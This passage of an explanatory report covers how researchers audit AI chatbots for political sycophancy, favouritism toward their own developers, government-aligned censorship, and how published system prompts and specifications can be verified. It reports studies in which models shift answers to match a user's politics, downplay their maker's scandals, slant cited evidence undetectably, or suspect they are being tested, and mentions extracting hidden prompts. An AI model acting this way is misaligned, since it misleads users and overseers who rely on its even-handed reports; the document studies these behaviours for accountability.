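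The models may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas a model with a firm political leaning should have moved less. But the correlation comes from six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. The distinction hardly matters for a conservative user, since the answers change either way.

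OpenAI found that strongly liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did. This seems to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's results, but both can be true because OpenAI measured how far the model ended up from neutral, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far it moved. Suppose a model normally sits at −2, where 0 is neutral. If a liberal question moves it to −3 and a conservative one moves it to +1, the conservative question has caused the larger shift, even though it leaves the model closer to neutral.

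A user's political identity and their opinion on an issue can affect a model's answers separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, varying whether the user revealed a political identity, an opinion, both or neither. Some models responded more to the identity and others to the opinion, so a tester can't predict a model's response to one from its response to the other. When users revealed both, the combined shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

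A better audit would run every question at least three times, with a liberal asker, a conservative one and one who reveals nothing, and publish all three scores. An average could hide how much the answers change with the asker. If a fifth of users said they were conservative and a fifth said they were progressive, a typical model in Törnberg and Schimmel's study would be closer to Democrats on about 68% of questions overall, only slightly less than the usual score, even though the conservatives would get answers that leaned clearly to the right.

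### What a lean says about the owner

GPT is the clearest case of a model whose lean doesn't match the politics of its company's largest political donor. Greg Brockman gave to Trump's main super PAC, but GPT is far from leaning Republican.

GPT's left lean doesn't rule out a smaller influence from him. GPT might have leaned further left without him, or it might favour his interests on a narrow subject such as AI regulation, which a general test would miss. OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT should have no political bias also still applies.

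DeepSeek V4 Pro's results suggest that a left lean on American questions usually has little to do with a model's owner. DeepSeek's founder can't legally donate to American campaigns, and the model argued against the death penalty, which China still uses widely. Gab set out to build a conservative chatbot, but its chatbot still gave left-leaning arguments half the time. Shared training data and similar post-training methods explain this pattern better than the politics of five companies' owners.

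A model's lean towards its owner's party is more informative when most other models lean the other way, so Grok 4.7's recommendations deserve attention. The Decoder makes a similar argument about the Post's test, in which Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matched Musk's. It infers that someone probably intervened on that subject, but one answer is weak evidence for this because many people unconnected to xAI hold the same position.

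Convovo's result is stronger because it covers hundreds of races, but it has an innocent explanation too. xAI belongs to the same company as X, so it has a commercial reason to let Grok search X, where it may find many conservative posts. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that xAI deliberately tilted Grok's recommendations. If a deliberate tilt would produce such a result 80% of the time, and ordinary use of X and other sources would produce it 20% of the time, the belief should rise to

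(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

That would justify asking xAI how it chooses and ranks Grok's sources, but not accusing Musk of having rigged them.

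## Testing whether a model protects its own developer

Every AI developer would like its scandals to look small, whatever its owner's politics. A tester can therefore state in advance what bias would serve the owner, which is hard to do with a left–right score. If GPT describes OpenAI's controversies more gently than other companies' models do, OpenAI clearly benefits. The other models also provide the standard of comparison, so the tester doesn't have to define a political centre.

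In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies for partiality, or how much more favourably a model discusses its own developer's controversies than those of other companies. Their measure allows for differences between models and between stories.

### How the test works

The researchers searched two years of New York Times articles and popular links on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and found more than 5,600 candidate stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each one on how relevant it was to a single company, how controversial it was and how much it could damage the company's reputation. It then grouped stories about the same event, which left 193. Suggestions from four experts added 17, and the researchers added another 15 about DeepSeek and Alibaba by hand because the search had found only 12 about the two combined. They couldn't get the full text of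 19 stories, so the final set had 206.

The researchers chose three models from each company, including the oldest and newest main models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. They presented the stories to each model using 25 prompt templates that imitate different users. In some, the user asks for a summary or asks whether the article is accurate. In others, a subscriber asks whether to boycott the company, or an employee asks whether the story is a reason to quit.

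A judge model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language about the company, its substance and how much damaging information it left out. The answer's overall score is the average of the three, with higher scores meaning more favourable answers. Judges from different companies took turns, and the researchers didn't tell them which model had written the answer.

Finke and Casper preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. They later disclosed a few slips, including two of the 25 scoring guides that had reversed scales, so they flipped those scores. Their plan also contradicted itself about whether to test for partiality in one direction or both. They reported the two-directional test, but the same four companies showed an effect under either test.

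### Separating loyalty from leniency

A model might score high on its own company's stories because it is lenient about everyone, or because its company's scandals happen to be minor. The researchers' equation accounts for both:

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

Y is the score of one answer and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the model that answered (α), the story (β), the judge (γ) and the prompt template (ν), and ε is the unexplained remainder. χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own company and −½ if it isn't, so θ is how much ownership changes the score.

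The story adjustment compares a company's models with other models on the same stories. The model adjustment compares how the company's models handle stories about their own developer and stories about other companies. An invented example with stories about two companies, A and B, shows why the test needs both comparisons.

| Average score (invented) | Stories about A | Stories about B |
|---|---|---|
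| A's models | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| B's models | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Models from a third company, C | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A's models seem slightly harder on A than on B, so the first row alone would clear them. But C's models, which have no stake in either company, score A's stories 0.6 points lower than B's, which suggests that A's scandals are worse. A's models show a gap of only 0.1. Their partiality is therefore

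(2.9 − 3.0) − (2.0 − 2.6) = 0.5 points.

For B's models, the same calculation gives (2.8 − 2.2) − (2.6 − 2.0) = 0. They are a little more lenient than C's models, but by the same amount for both companies, so this isn't partiality.

Without C's models, the two-company comparison would give (2.9 − 3.0) − (2.2 − 2.8) = 0.5, which is the sum of A's and B's partiality. A tester couldn't tell whether A's models accounted for all of it or each company's models for half. With seven companies, there are always several others to compare against.

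### Which models favoured their makers

θ ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 would mean a model always gave the most favourable answers about its own company and the least favourable about the others. Scores run from 1 to 5, a range of 4 points, so the 0.5 points in the example would give a θ of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval | Range across its three models |
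|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.130 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.048 to 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.037 to 0.057 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.031 to 0.047 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | −0.003 to 0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.026 to 0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.025 to 0.000 |

The researchers checked whether chance could explain these figures by shuffling the unexplained parts of the scores a million times and recalculating θ each time. For the first four companies, the shuffled data almost never produced an effect as large as the real one. Testing seven companies raises the risk of a false positive, but the evidence for all four remained very strong after a correction for this (p < 0.00001). The researchers found no evidence of partiality at Alibaba, Meta or Google.

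xAI's 0.148 equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's 0.036 about 0.14. A reader would hardly notice either in a single answer. In one of the more extreme cases, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts and was asked how the user should treat xAI as a result. It recommended no changes and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk". That answer would be defensible on its own, and only the comparison with hundreds of others shows a pattern. A journalist who is writing about xAI can avoid much of the problem by using another company's model.

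In all four companies with an effect, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be improving, that newer ones may be better at recognising a test, or that the pattern may be a coincidence. If the order within each company were random, the newest of three models would score lowest in all four about once in 81 tries. But the evidence for a trend is thin, because Grok 4.3 tied with another xAI model at 0.130 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 against GPT-4o's 0.032. Only DeepSeek shows a clear drop, from 0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro, and its older R1 had already scored 0.065.

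Recognising a test could instead increase the measured partiality, because a model that suspects a story is fake has a reason to dismiss bad news. Two Claude models wrote in at least 23 answers that the user might be testing them with a fake story, typically when the story described events after their training. A keyword search for such suspicions matched 22% of Claude's answers about Anthropic and 9% of its answers about other companies. Adjusting for the date when each model's training data ended barely changed Anthropic's partiality, from 0.047 to 0.045, so newer stories about Anthropic don't explain it.

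### What the scores could be missing

Using models as judges is less of a problem than it seems. The researchers looked for signs that judges favoured their own companies and found none. A mistake shared by all the judges, such as confusing politeness with approval, would also mostly cancel out, because it would raise scores for a model's own company and other companies alike.

The scoring guides are a greater concern because many of them measure how favorable an answer is to the company, not whether it is correct. On the boycott question, for instance, advice to boycott scores 1 and advice against it scores 5. Claude might know more than other models about Anthropic's side of a dispute, so a more favorable answer could be better informed. θ also can't show whether xAI's models are lenient toward xAI or unusually harsh toward its competitors.

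The choice of stories matters most for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had few stories each. Answers about the same story tend to resemble each other, like Anthropic's pairs of requests on the same topic, so the confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty about how the models would treat future scandals.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) kept the stories identical except for the company's name. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

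In another test, a user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for research on whether interesting work matters. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. The user could not have detected the slant, because each citation was relevant.

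Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the other models mentioned one in less than 1% of cases. Such a warning is useful, but users can't learn from it which papers are missing.

Both studies found that Claude models favour Anthropic and that Gemini doesn't favour Google. Their results differ for OpenAI, where the small effect in the first study may depend on the subject being scandals. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results as a ranking, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and may have ended up with tests that are especially likely to expose its weaknesses.

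### Why a model might favour its maker

Finke and Casper offer three explanations for why a model might protect its developer, and don't choose between them. The company may have trained the model to do this deliberately or by accident, or the model may have developed the tendency by itself.

The study cites the passage in Claude's constitution about avoiding harm to Anthropic as possible evidence of intent. But that passage concerns harm caused by Claude's own behaviour, and a fair list of research papers about job satisfaction wouldn't harm Anthropic. Claude's slant in the job test therefore doesn't follow from the passage, although training could have taught Claude a broader loyalty than Anthropic intended. For xAI, which had the largest effect, the study mentions the February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. xAI withdrew the instruction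 long before releasing the models in the study, so it can't directly explain their answers, but it shows that someone at the company had been willing to protect the owner in this way.

A model could come to favour its developer by accident if its training text includes material by the company's own staff, who presumably describe the company more kindly than outsiders do. Research on state propaganda shows that training text can have this kind of effect without any instruction to the model. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues gave an open Meta model extra training on media coordinated by the Chinese state. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. It is unknown whether developers' training data contains enough of their own publicity to matter.

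The third explanation has some experimental support too. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models assign positive and negative words to competing names. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its choices when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but in only 10% when the prompt identified it as a competitor's model. The effect was weaker for chief executives, with GPT-4o's preference for Sam Altman over Dario Amodei falling from 80% to 67%. Models also came to prefer a fictitious company when the prompt named it as their maker.

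So a model may associate itself with good things and extend that association to its maker, even if nobody trained it to defend that particular company. Finke and Casper consider a much stronger claim, that a model might protect its developer's reputation to preserve itself, but word associations don't show that a model has such a plan.

Self-preference can't explain all of a model's partiality to its developer. GPT-4o showed no preference for itself over Claude or Gemini when used through the API without a prompt identifying it. Yet it was slightly partial to OpenAI in the news study, which also used an API. Unless it inferred its identity from the stories, something else must have contributed, such as what it had learned about OpenAI in training.

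The API result also makes Google's clean record less certain. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the three Google models in the news study, was similarly confused about its identity over the API, but when a prompt told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Google over OpenAI in 85% of its choices. The Gemini app might therefore be more partial than the study suggests. An app's prompt can also reduce bias. In a different test by Betley and colleagues, Claude's estimates shifted towards whichever number would send money to a good cause, but the system prompt from Claude's consumer app often greatly reduced the shift.

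Repeating the news study with false identities would help separate the explanations. If Grok defended OpenAI when its prompt named OpenAI as its developer, the cause would be self-preference. If it still defended xAI, the bias would have to come from training, and only internal records could show whether xAI had intended it.

### Whether models share their creators' politics

An owner has interests beyond the company's reputation, and a model could be fair about its maker's scandals while favouring a political party. In late 2024, for *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then had each model rate, in a new conversation, how positive each of its own descriptions was. This is more natural than a quiz, because nothing in the first conversation indicates that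 the description will be checked for an opinion.

The largest differences were between languages and between regions. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favorable to figures associated with progressive causes, such as equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

That contrast fits Musk's politics, but the other American results fit them less well. Meta's models resembled Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's resembled Grok, even though Musk was then the Republicans' largest donor and Anthropic had prominent Democratic backers. The paper's title also overstates what its method can show, because Buyl and colleagues compared models by company and country without measuring the politics of any owner or employee. They say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences.

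The link between a model and a powerful interest is clearest in China. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political questions, wording each question three ways and counting the majority answer. Five questions concerned China's treatment of minorities, alleged abuses in Xinjiang, rule over Tibet, claims in the South China Sea and artificial islands. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five. The other eight models did so in only 3 of their 40 answers: Gemini and the French model Mistral on Tibet, and Mistral on the islands.

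This doesn't by itself show government influence, since a model trained on more Chinese text might pick up the same views. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) examined that explanation by asking models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

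The language of the questions made less difference than the model's origin, which suggests that Chinese training text isn't the main cause. If it were, Chinese models should behave much more like foreign ones when people write in English. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the explanation that Chinese models are less capable in general. ChatGLM, which came out before China's content rules took effect in August 2023, refused only 10% of the questions. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the difference, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

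General caution about politics may also explain some of the Chinese models' low compliance, but *InfoOps Bench* (2026) concluded that political censorship accounted for part of it. The paper compared how 19 models handled ordinary political content and 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China. Ten models treated the two much alike, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about the critical claims (83%) than with harmless ones (70%).

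Testers should measure loyalty to a company and loyalty to a government separately, because a model can evidently treat its maker fairly and still follow a government's line. Alibaba's models showed no partiality towards Alibaba. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed the test.

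When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look for such loyalties inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and described a test of how that feature affects answers to 30 neutral questions. Researchers could next search for a feature linked to loyalty to DeepSeek itself. Finding one would show that the loyalty is in the weights and not just in a system prompt, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

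Government influence can also reach models that the government doesn't regulate. Waight and colleagues had people compare commercial models' Chinese and English answers about China's leaders and institutions, and the raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75% of cases. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. American developers presumably didn't intend either result.

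### A test for the owner's party and candidates

None of these studies tests whether a chatbot favours its owner's party or the candidates its owner paid to support. The comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia described earlier came closest. It found no extra bias in the biographies of Republicans whose races Musk's America PAC spent money on, but it examined an encyclopedia, not the answers Grok gives to voters.

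The partiality test would need only a few changes. A tester would collect negative news stories about several hundred candidates, put them to models from every major developer and score how favourable the answers were. Super PACs have to report which candidates they spend money for or against, so the tester could mark the ones that each developer's owners or executives had helped to fund. The equation would become

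Y = μ + α + β + λP + δF + ε

As before, α adjusts for the model and β for the story. P is +½ for a Republican and −½ for a Democrat, and each model has its own λ, which accounts for its general partisan lean. F is +½ if the model's owner or executives funded the candidate and −½ otherwise. δ measures how much more favorably a model treats funded candidates, compared with other members of the same party and with how other companies' models treat those candidates. The tester would also need the adjustments for judges and templates, which are left out here for brevity.

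Alex Bores would be a useful candidate to include, since money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president went to opposite sides in his primary, but one candidate isn't enough. Suppose that, after all adjustments, a model's scores typically vary by 0.4 points from candidate to candidate, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a favour of 0.15 points. The number of candidates needed in each group, funded and unfunded, is about

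2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 / 0.15)² ≈ 112.

Both inputs are invented, but they show that a test limited to about 35 Senate races would miss all but a fairly heavy slant.

This design can't detect favouritism towards a whole party, because λ combines it with any lean from ordinary training. To detect it, the tester would have to repeat the questions for months and check whether λ changed when the owner's allegiance changed, as Musk's did twice in 2025.

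Donations from the final weeks become public only after the election, so the tester should save the models' answers before the vote, publish the rule for deciding which candidates count as funded, and apply that rule once the filings come out.

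## Comparing published instructions with the model people use

A model's answers rarely show why it leans politically. Some developers publish system prompts and behaviour specifications, and outsiders who compare these with the model's answers can sometimes find an unannounced instruction or a broken promise. The comparison is reliable only if the published text is the one in use, and developers seldom offer proof of that.

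### Who publishes what

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, disclosed their main models' system prompts. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024. xAI had put five sets of prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and their edit history. The sets covered Grok 4, Grok 3, a feature that explains posts on X, the Grok account that replies to posts, and the text that xAI inserts before requests to its API.

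In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) wrote that by the following spring Anthropic was the only major developer still publishing its consumer chatbot's prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for continuing to publish its prompts and specification.

| Developer | System prompt of the consumer app | Behaviour specification |
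|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version for each current model, with dated revisions | Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI | None for ChatGPT | Model Spec, with a public change log |
| xAI | On GitHub, but with no update after November 2025 | None |
| Google | None | None for Gemini |
| Meta | None | None |
| DeepSeek | None | None |

The last column follows Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, which counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published a specification. Google DeepMind released rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow in 2022, but Chan could not tell whether those rules still apply to the company's models.

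The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign its safety chapter to report each model's specification and system prompt to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign that chapter, but xAI signed it, so the AI Office may hold Grok prompts that journalists can't read.

xAI seems to have abandoned its public record. xAI's list of its GitHub projects gives 18 November 2025 as the last update to the Grok prompts, while three of its other projects have updates from 10 September 2026. Grok 4.6 came out in between, so the collection had no prompt written for that model at least until September. xAI could still be using the old text, but this would be surprising for a company that changed Grok's prompts on about five of ten days in July 2025. Reports of Grok's absurd praise for Musk appeared shortly after the last update. If xAI stopped the praise with a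 new instruction, the collection doesn't contain it.

xAI has released one newer prompt. In July 2026 it published the code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, including the main system prompt. Willison noted that the code arrived as a single entry with no earlier versions. A prompt for writing software also reveals little about how Grok handles politics.

### Running the check on July 2025

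An outsider can check a published prompt by finding the text and the date it took effect, looking for gaps in the version history, and comparing the text with the model's answers from the same days. If the company later admits which instructions it was using, the outsider can also compare those with the published text.

Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 show why that last comparison matters. Two days later, Willison read the published prompt and guessed that two lines, about biased media and "politically incorrect" claims, had caused the posts. Ian Bicking, another programmer, objected that a small edit to a system prompt would not make other companies' models racist. On 12 July xAI blamed three different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noted the same day, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*,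 that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, so he could not have found it there when he made his guess.

Willison later added two corrections to that post, but neither affects the missing line. In the post, he had also relayed a claim that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, was refusing to reveal its system prompt. He later wrote that this might be a display bug, and that the text people did get out of Grok 4 Heavy might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching. A prompt that users extract from a model is therefore weaker evidence than one the company itself quotes.

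The missing line shows that the prompt in use differed from the published one for up to 16 hours, but not that xAI meant to hide anything. Willison described the company's process for updating GitHub as manual, so nobody may have noticed that the code update of 7 July had made the two prompts differ. xAI also quoted the line four days later, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to hide it.

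The record was more useful on 15 July, when xAI tried to stop Grok from looking up Musk's opinions, because anyone could read the new instructions in dated entries. Willison could see that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to an instruction that discouraged Grok from searching the web for its own identity.

The dates in such a history are not proof, however, because Git, the software behind it, lets whoever makes an entry choose the date. Willison openly backdates entries in his archive of Claude's prompts to match Anthropic's release of each version. A company could use the same feature to fill a gap later, so anyone checking should keep copies or use ones that an independent archive made at the time.

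Willison's archive is a good example to follow. As he explains in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), a program collects Anthropic's published prompts once a day and marks each changed word. He has an OpenAI model summarise the changes, partly because he worries that a prompt could affect Claude's view of it.

### What readers can learn from Claude's prompts

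Anthropic's prompts contain several instructions about politics. One, added to the section on even-handedness in April 2026, lets Claude refuse to give a one-word answer about a contested issue or public figure. A tester who demands "yes" or "no" and gets a paragraph can now find the reason in the prompt.

The same update removed a statement that Donald Trump is the current president. Willison attributes the removal to newer training data. The older model's data ended too early to show reliably who had taken office, while the new model's data ran to January 2026. Without this context, the removal could look like a political edit.

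The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison reproduces, also covers Anthropic's own dispute with the government. In June 2026 the company suspended two models for 19 days because of US export controls. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm this, give a fair account without personal opinions, and refer users to the company's statement for more. A critic could fairly object that the prompt links only to the company's side of the story. Without the published prompt, the critic would have to infer this preference from many answers.

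### What a published prompt leaves out

Anthropic is more open than its competitors, but it publishes only part of what Claude receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the published text is one version of the core prompt, and the company uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which it doesn't publish. Questions about a current election often need a search, so voters who ask them are especially likely to get an unpublished version.

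The published text also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, such as web search. Willison got Claude to list 23 tools in April. A tool's description can affect political answers, for instance if it recommends some news sources over others. In September he asked Claude Fable 5.1 when it may end a conversation, and it gave detailed rules that were not in the published prompt. Claude attributed them to extra text that Anthropic adds depending on which features are on. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this explanation fits Anthropic's notice.

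Some prompts have blanks that the app fills in for each conversation. Claude's prompt has one for the current date and time, which is harmless. In December 2024 a security researcher found that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. These details could change a political answer, because a handle or location may suggest a party and models adapt to the asker's apparent beliefs. Two users could then get different answers under the same published template.

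Testing through an API doesn't avoid hidden text. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API in August 2025, it answered correctly, although he hadn't supplied it. Someone else extracted what appeared to be the hidden prompt, which dealt with matters such as answer length. xAI published the instructions for Grok's API in 2025, so a researcher could at least check whether they are about as long as the hidden text the Convovo study found in that API.

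Even a complete prompt would not show how a model was post-trained or how a search engine ranks its results. The prompt might also belong to a different model from the one that answers. On 7 October 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot, an app that carries out tasks for its users, would use the best model for each task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He did not say which tasks would go to which model (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

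Grok Bot's users may not be able to tell which model answered them. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an article from a site that AI largely runs, compared two of the product's documents. According to a help article, Grok Bot doesn't show the underlying model, but a security page lists usage analytics that show which model handled each request. Both could be true if only administrators see the analytics. Neither tests of Grok nor tests of Claude in Anthropic's own app would cover an answer that Claude wrote under SpaceX's instructions. A newspaper that wants to test Grok Bot's politics therefore has to test Grok Bot itself, and repeat the test whenever the routing between models may have changed.

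### What a behaviour specification adds

A published specification lets outsiders identify answers that break a company's own rules. If a chatbot says, unprompted, that one candidate would be better for the economy, the answer is evidence of a political lean. If ChatGPT says this, it also violates the default of objectivity in OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company has to correct the answer or explain why the rule didn't apply.

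OpenAI also uses the Spec to train its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) describes it as a rulebook of about 28,000 words. The people who rate sample answers use it as a guide, and OpenAI has taught some models to reason about its contents before they answer. If ChatGPT's answers persistently differ from the Spec, then OpenAI is failing at something it trains for.

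Outsiders get the most from a specification when they can also read the system prompts. OpenAI has promised not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system prompts but doesn't publish them, so outsiders depend on leaks. In July 2025 Willison found that OpenAI had mostly stopped trying to keep ChatGPT from revealing its prompts. Several differently worded requests got him the same text, which is decent evidence that the text was real. xAI published prompts but no specification, so someone who found a slanted line could compare it only with slogans such as "truth-seeking" or with other lines in the same prompt.

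Chan points out that a developer that secretly favoured a party would be unlikely to write this into its specification, so good marks for following the document can't rule out a hidden loyalty. He also warns that pressure to report good marks could lead companies to make their rules vaguer or drop the hard ones.

### How closely models follow their own specifications

The 2025 study *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,360 test prompts, 20 for each published rule. For the main result, each developer's own model judged whether its answers complied with that developer's rules. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The researchers argued that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge.

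These scores don't rank the companies on political neutrality. Google's figure is based on the Sparrow rules of 2022, and Anthropic's on its 2023 constitution, which did not yet contain the default of even-handedness. The researchers also chose prompts that ranged from easy to difficult, so a score of 76% doesn't mean ordinary users see a breach in a quarter of answers.

The results for individual rules are more useful. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. The manipulation rule mainly concerns users who want help influencing particular groups of voters, so the low score suggests that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help campaigners, not that it took a side.

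Some apparent breaches come from a badly written rule. OpenAI's text asked the model to prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer, so the judges marked answers that explained how to perform CPR as violations. A strict judge could make the same mistake with a political rule, for example by penalising an answer that names the side with better evidence when the rule asks for balance.

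OpenAI published its own test in March 2026, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
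| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Part of the improvement is probably an artefact, because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. The model that did the grading also got the best score, and it may have preferred its own style. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by checking the grading instructions against answers that people had labelled. The drop from 89% to 87% is smaller than the margin of error on that difference, which is about 3.7 percentage points with 596 prompts each.

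The overall score is almost useless for detecting a political tilt. Each part of the Spec gets an average of 2.6 prompts. If a new model failed every prompt on one part, such as objectivity on contested questions, and its predecessor had passed them all, its total would fall by only about 0.4 points. Guo and Wolfe call the test low-resolution, and they left out trick questions. But OpenAI has published the prompts, so an outsider could write several hundred more for the political rules and use the same grading method.

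Unclear rules limit any such test. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025) put twelve models in situations where two values conflict and found more than 70,000 cases in which their behaviour diverged substantially. It traced some of this to gaps and ambiguities in the specifications. If a rule supports two answers, a tester can't call either a breach. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for contradictions within specifications, and cites OpenAI's public change log and test prompts among its sources.

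### Stronger proof that the published text is in use

After the events of July 2025, Willison suggested that xAI's GitHub collection should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. This would be simple to build and would prevent forgotten updates. But the software would catch a repeat of the July events only if it published the complete text that reaches the model, because the harmful lines had returned through a code update. xAI could also switch the software off.

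A signed record of changes to a model's instructions would be harder to falsify later. Each entry would contain the text of a change, the digital signature of the employee who approved it, and a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different code. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest entry could therefore tell if an earlier one had been altered. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. If xAI had kept one for Grok's prompts, the public might know whose account made the unexplained edits of February and May 2025. People still could not tell from the log whether Musk had asked for the edits, or whether the logged prompt was the one in use.

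Hardware attestation addresses that last problem by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the procedure. The chip hashes the program as it loads. When the program produces an answer, the chip signs a document containing that hash and a hash of the question and answer. The user's software checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the program's hash matches the one the company published.

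A chatbot would also need to include its prompt and model in the proof. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this by signing

h(π, σ_in, σ_M, y)

where h is the hash function, π is the system prompt, σ_in and σ_M are signed records that identify the inputs and the model, and y is the answer. If a developer secretly added a sentence to π, or sent the question to a competitor's model, the hash would no longer match.

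*Proof-of-Guardrail* describes a procedure that allows a secret input alongside the public program. A developer that put its system prompt in the secret input could produce a valid proof without revealing any of its instructions. The prompt and the rules for filling its slots therefore have to be public.

| Method | What it would prove | What could still tilt the answers | Readiness in late 2026 |
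|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | The publishing system released this text at deployment | Anything that bypasses the system, plus training and search | Easy to build, but xAI's collection has gone stale |
| Signed record of changes | Someone with a particular key approved this text, and nobody has altered the record since | A prompt that never entered the record, plus training and search | Common in web security, but no major chatbot is known to have one for its prompts |
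| Hardware attestation | This prompt and model produced this answer | A slant from training, or slanted search results among the inputs | Working designs, but major cloud services don't offer it for their hosted models |

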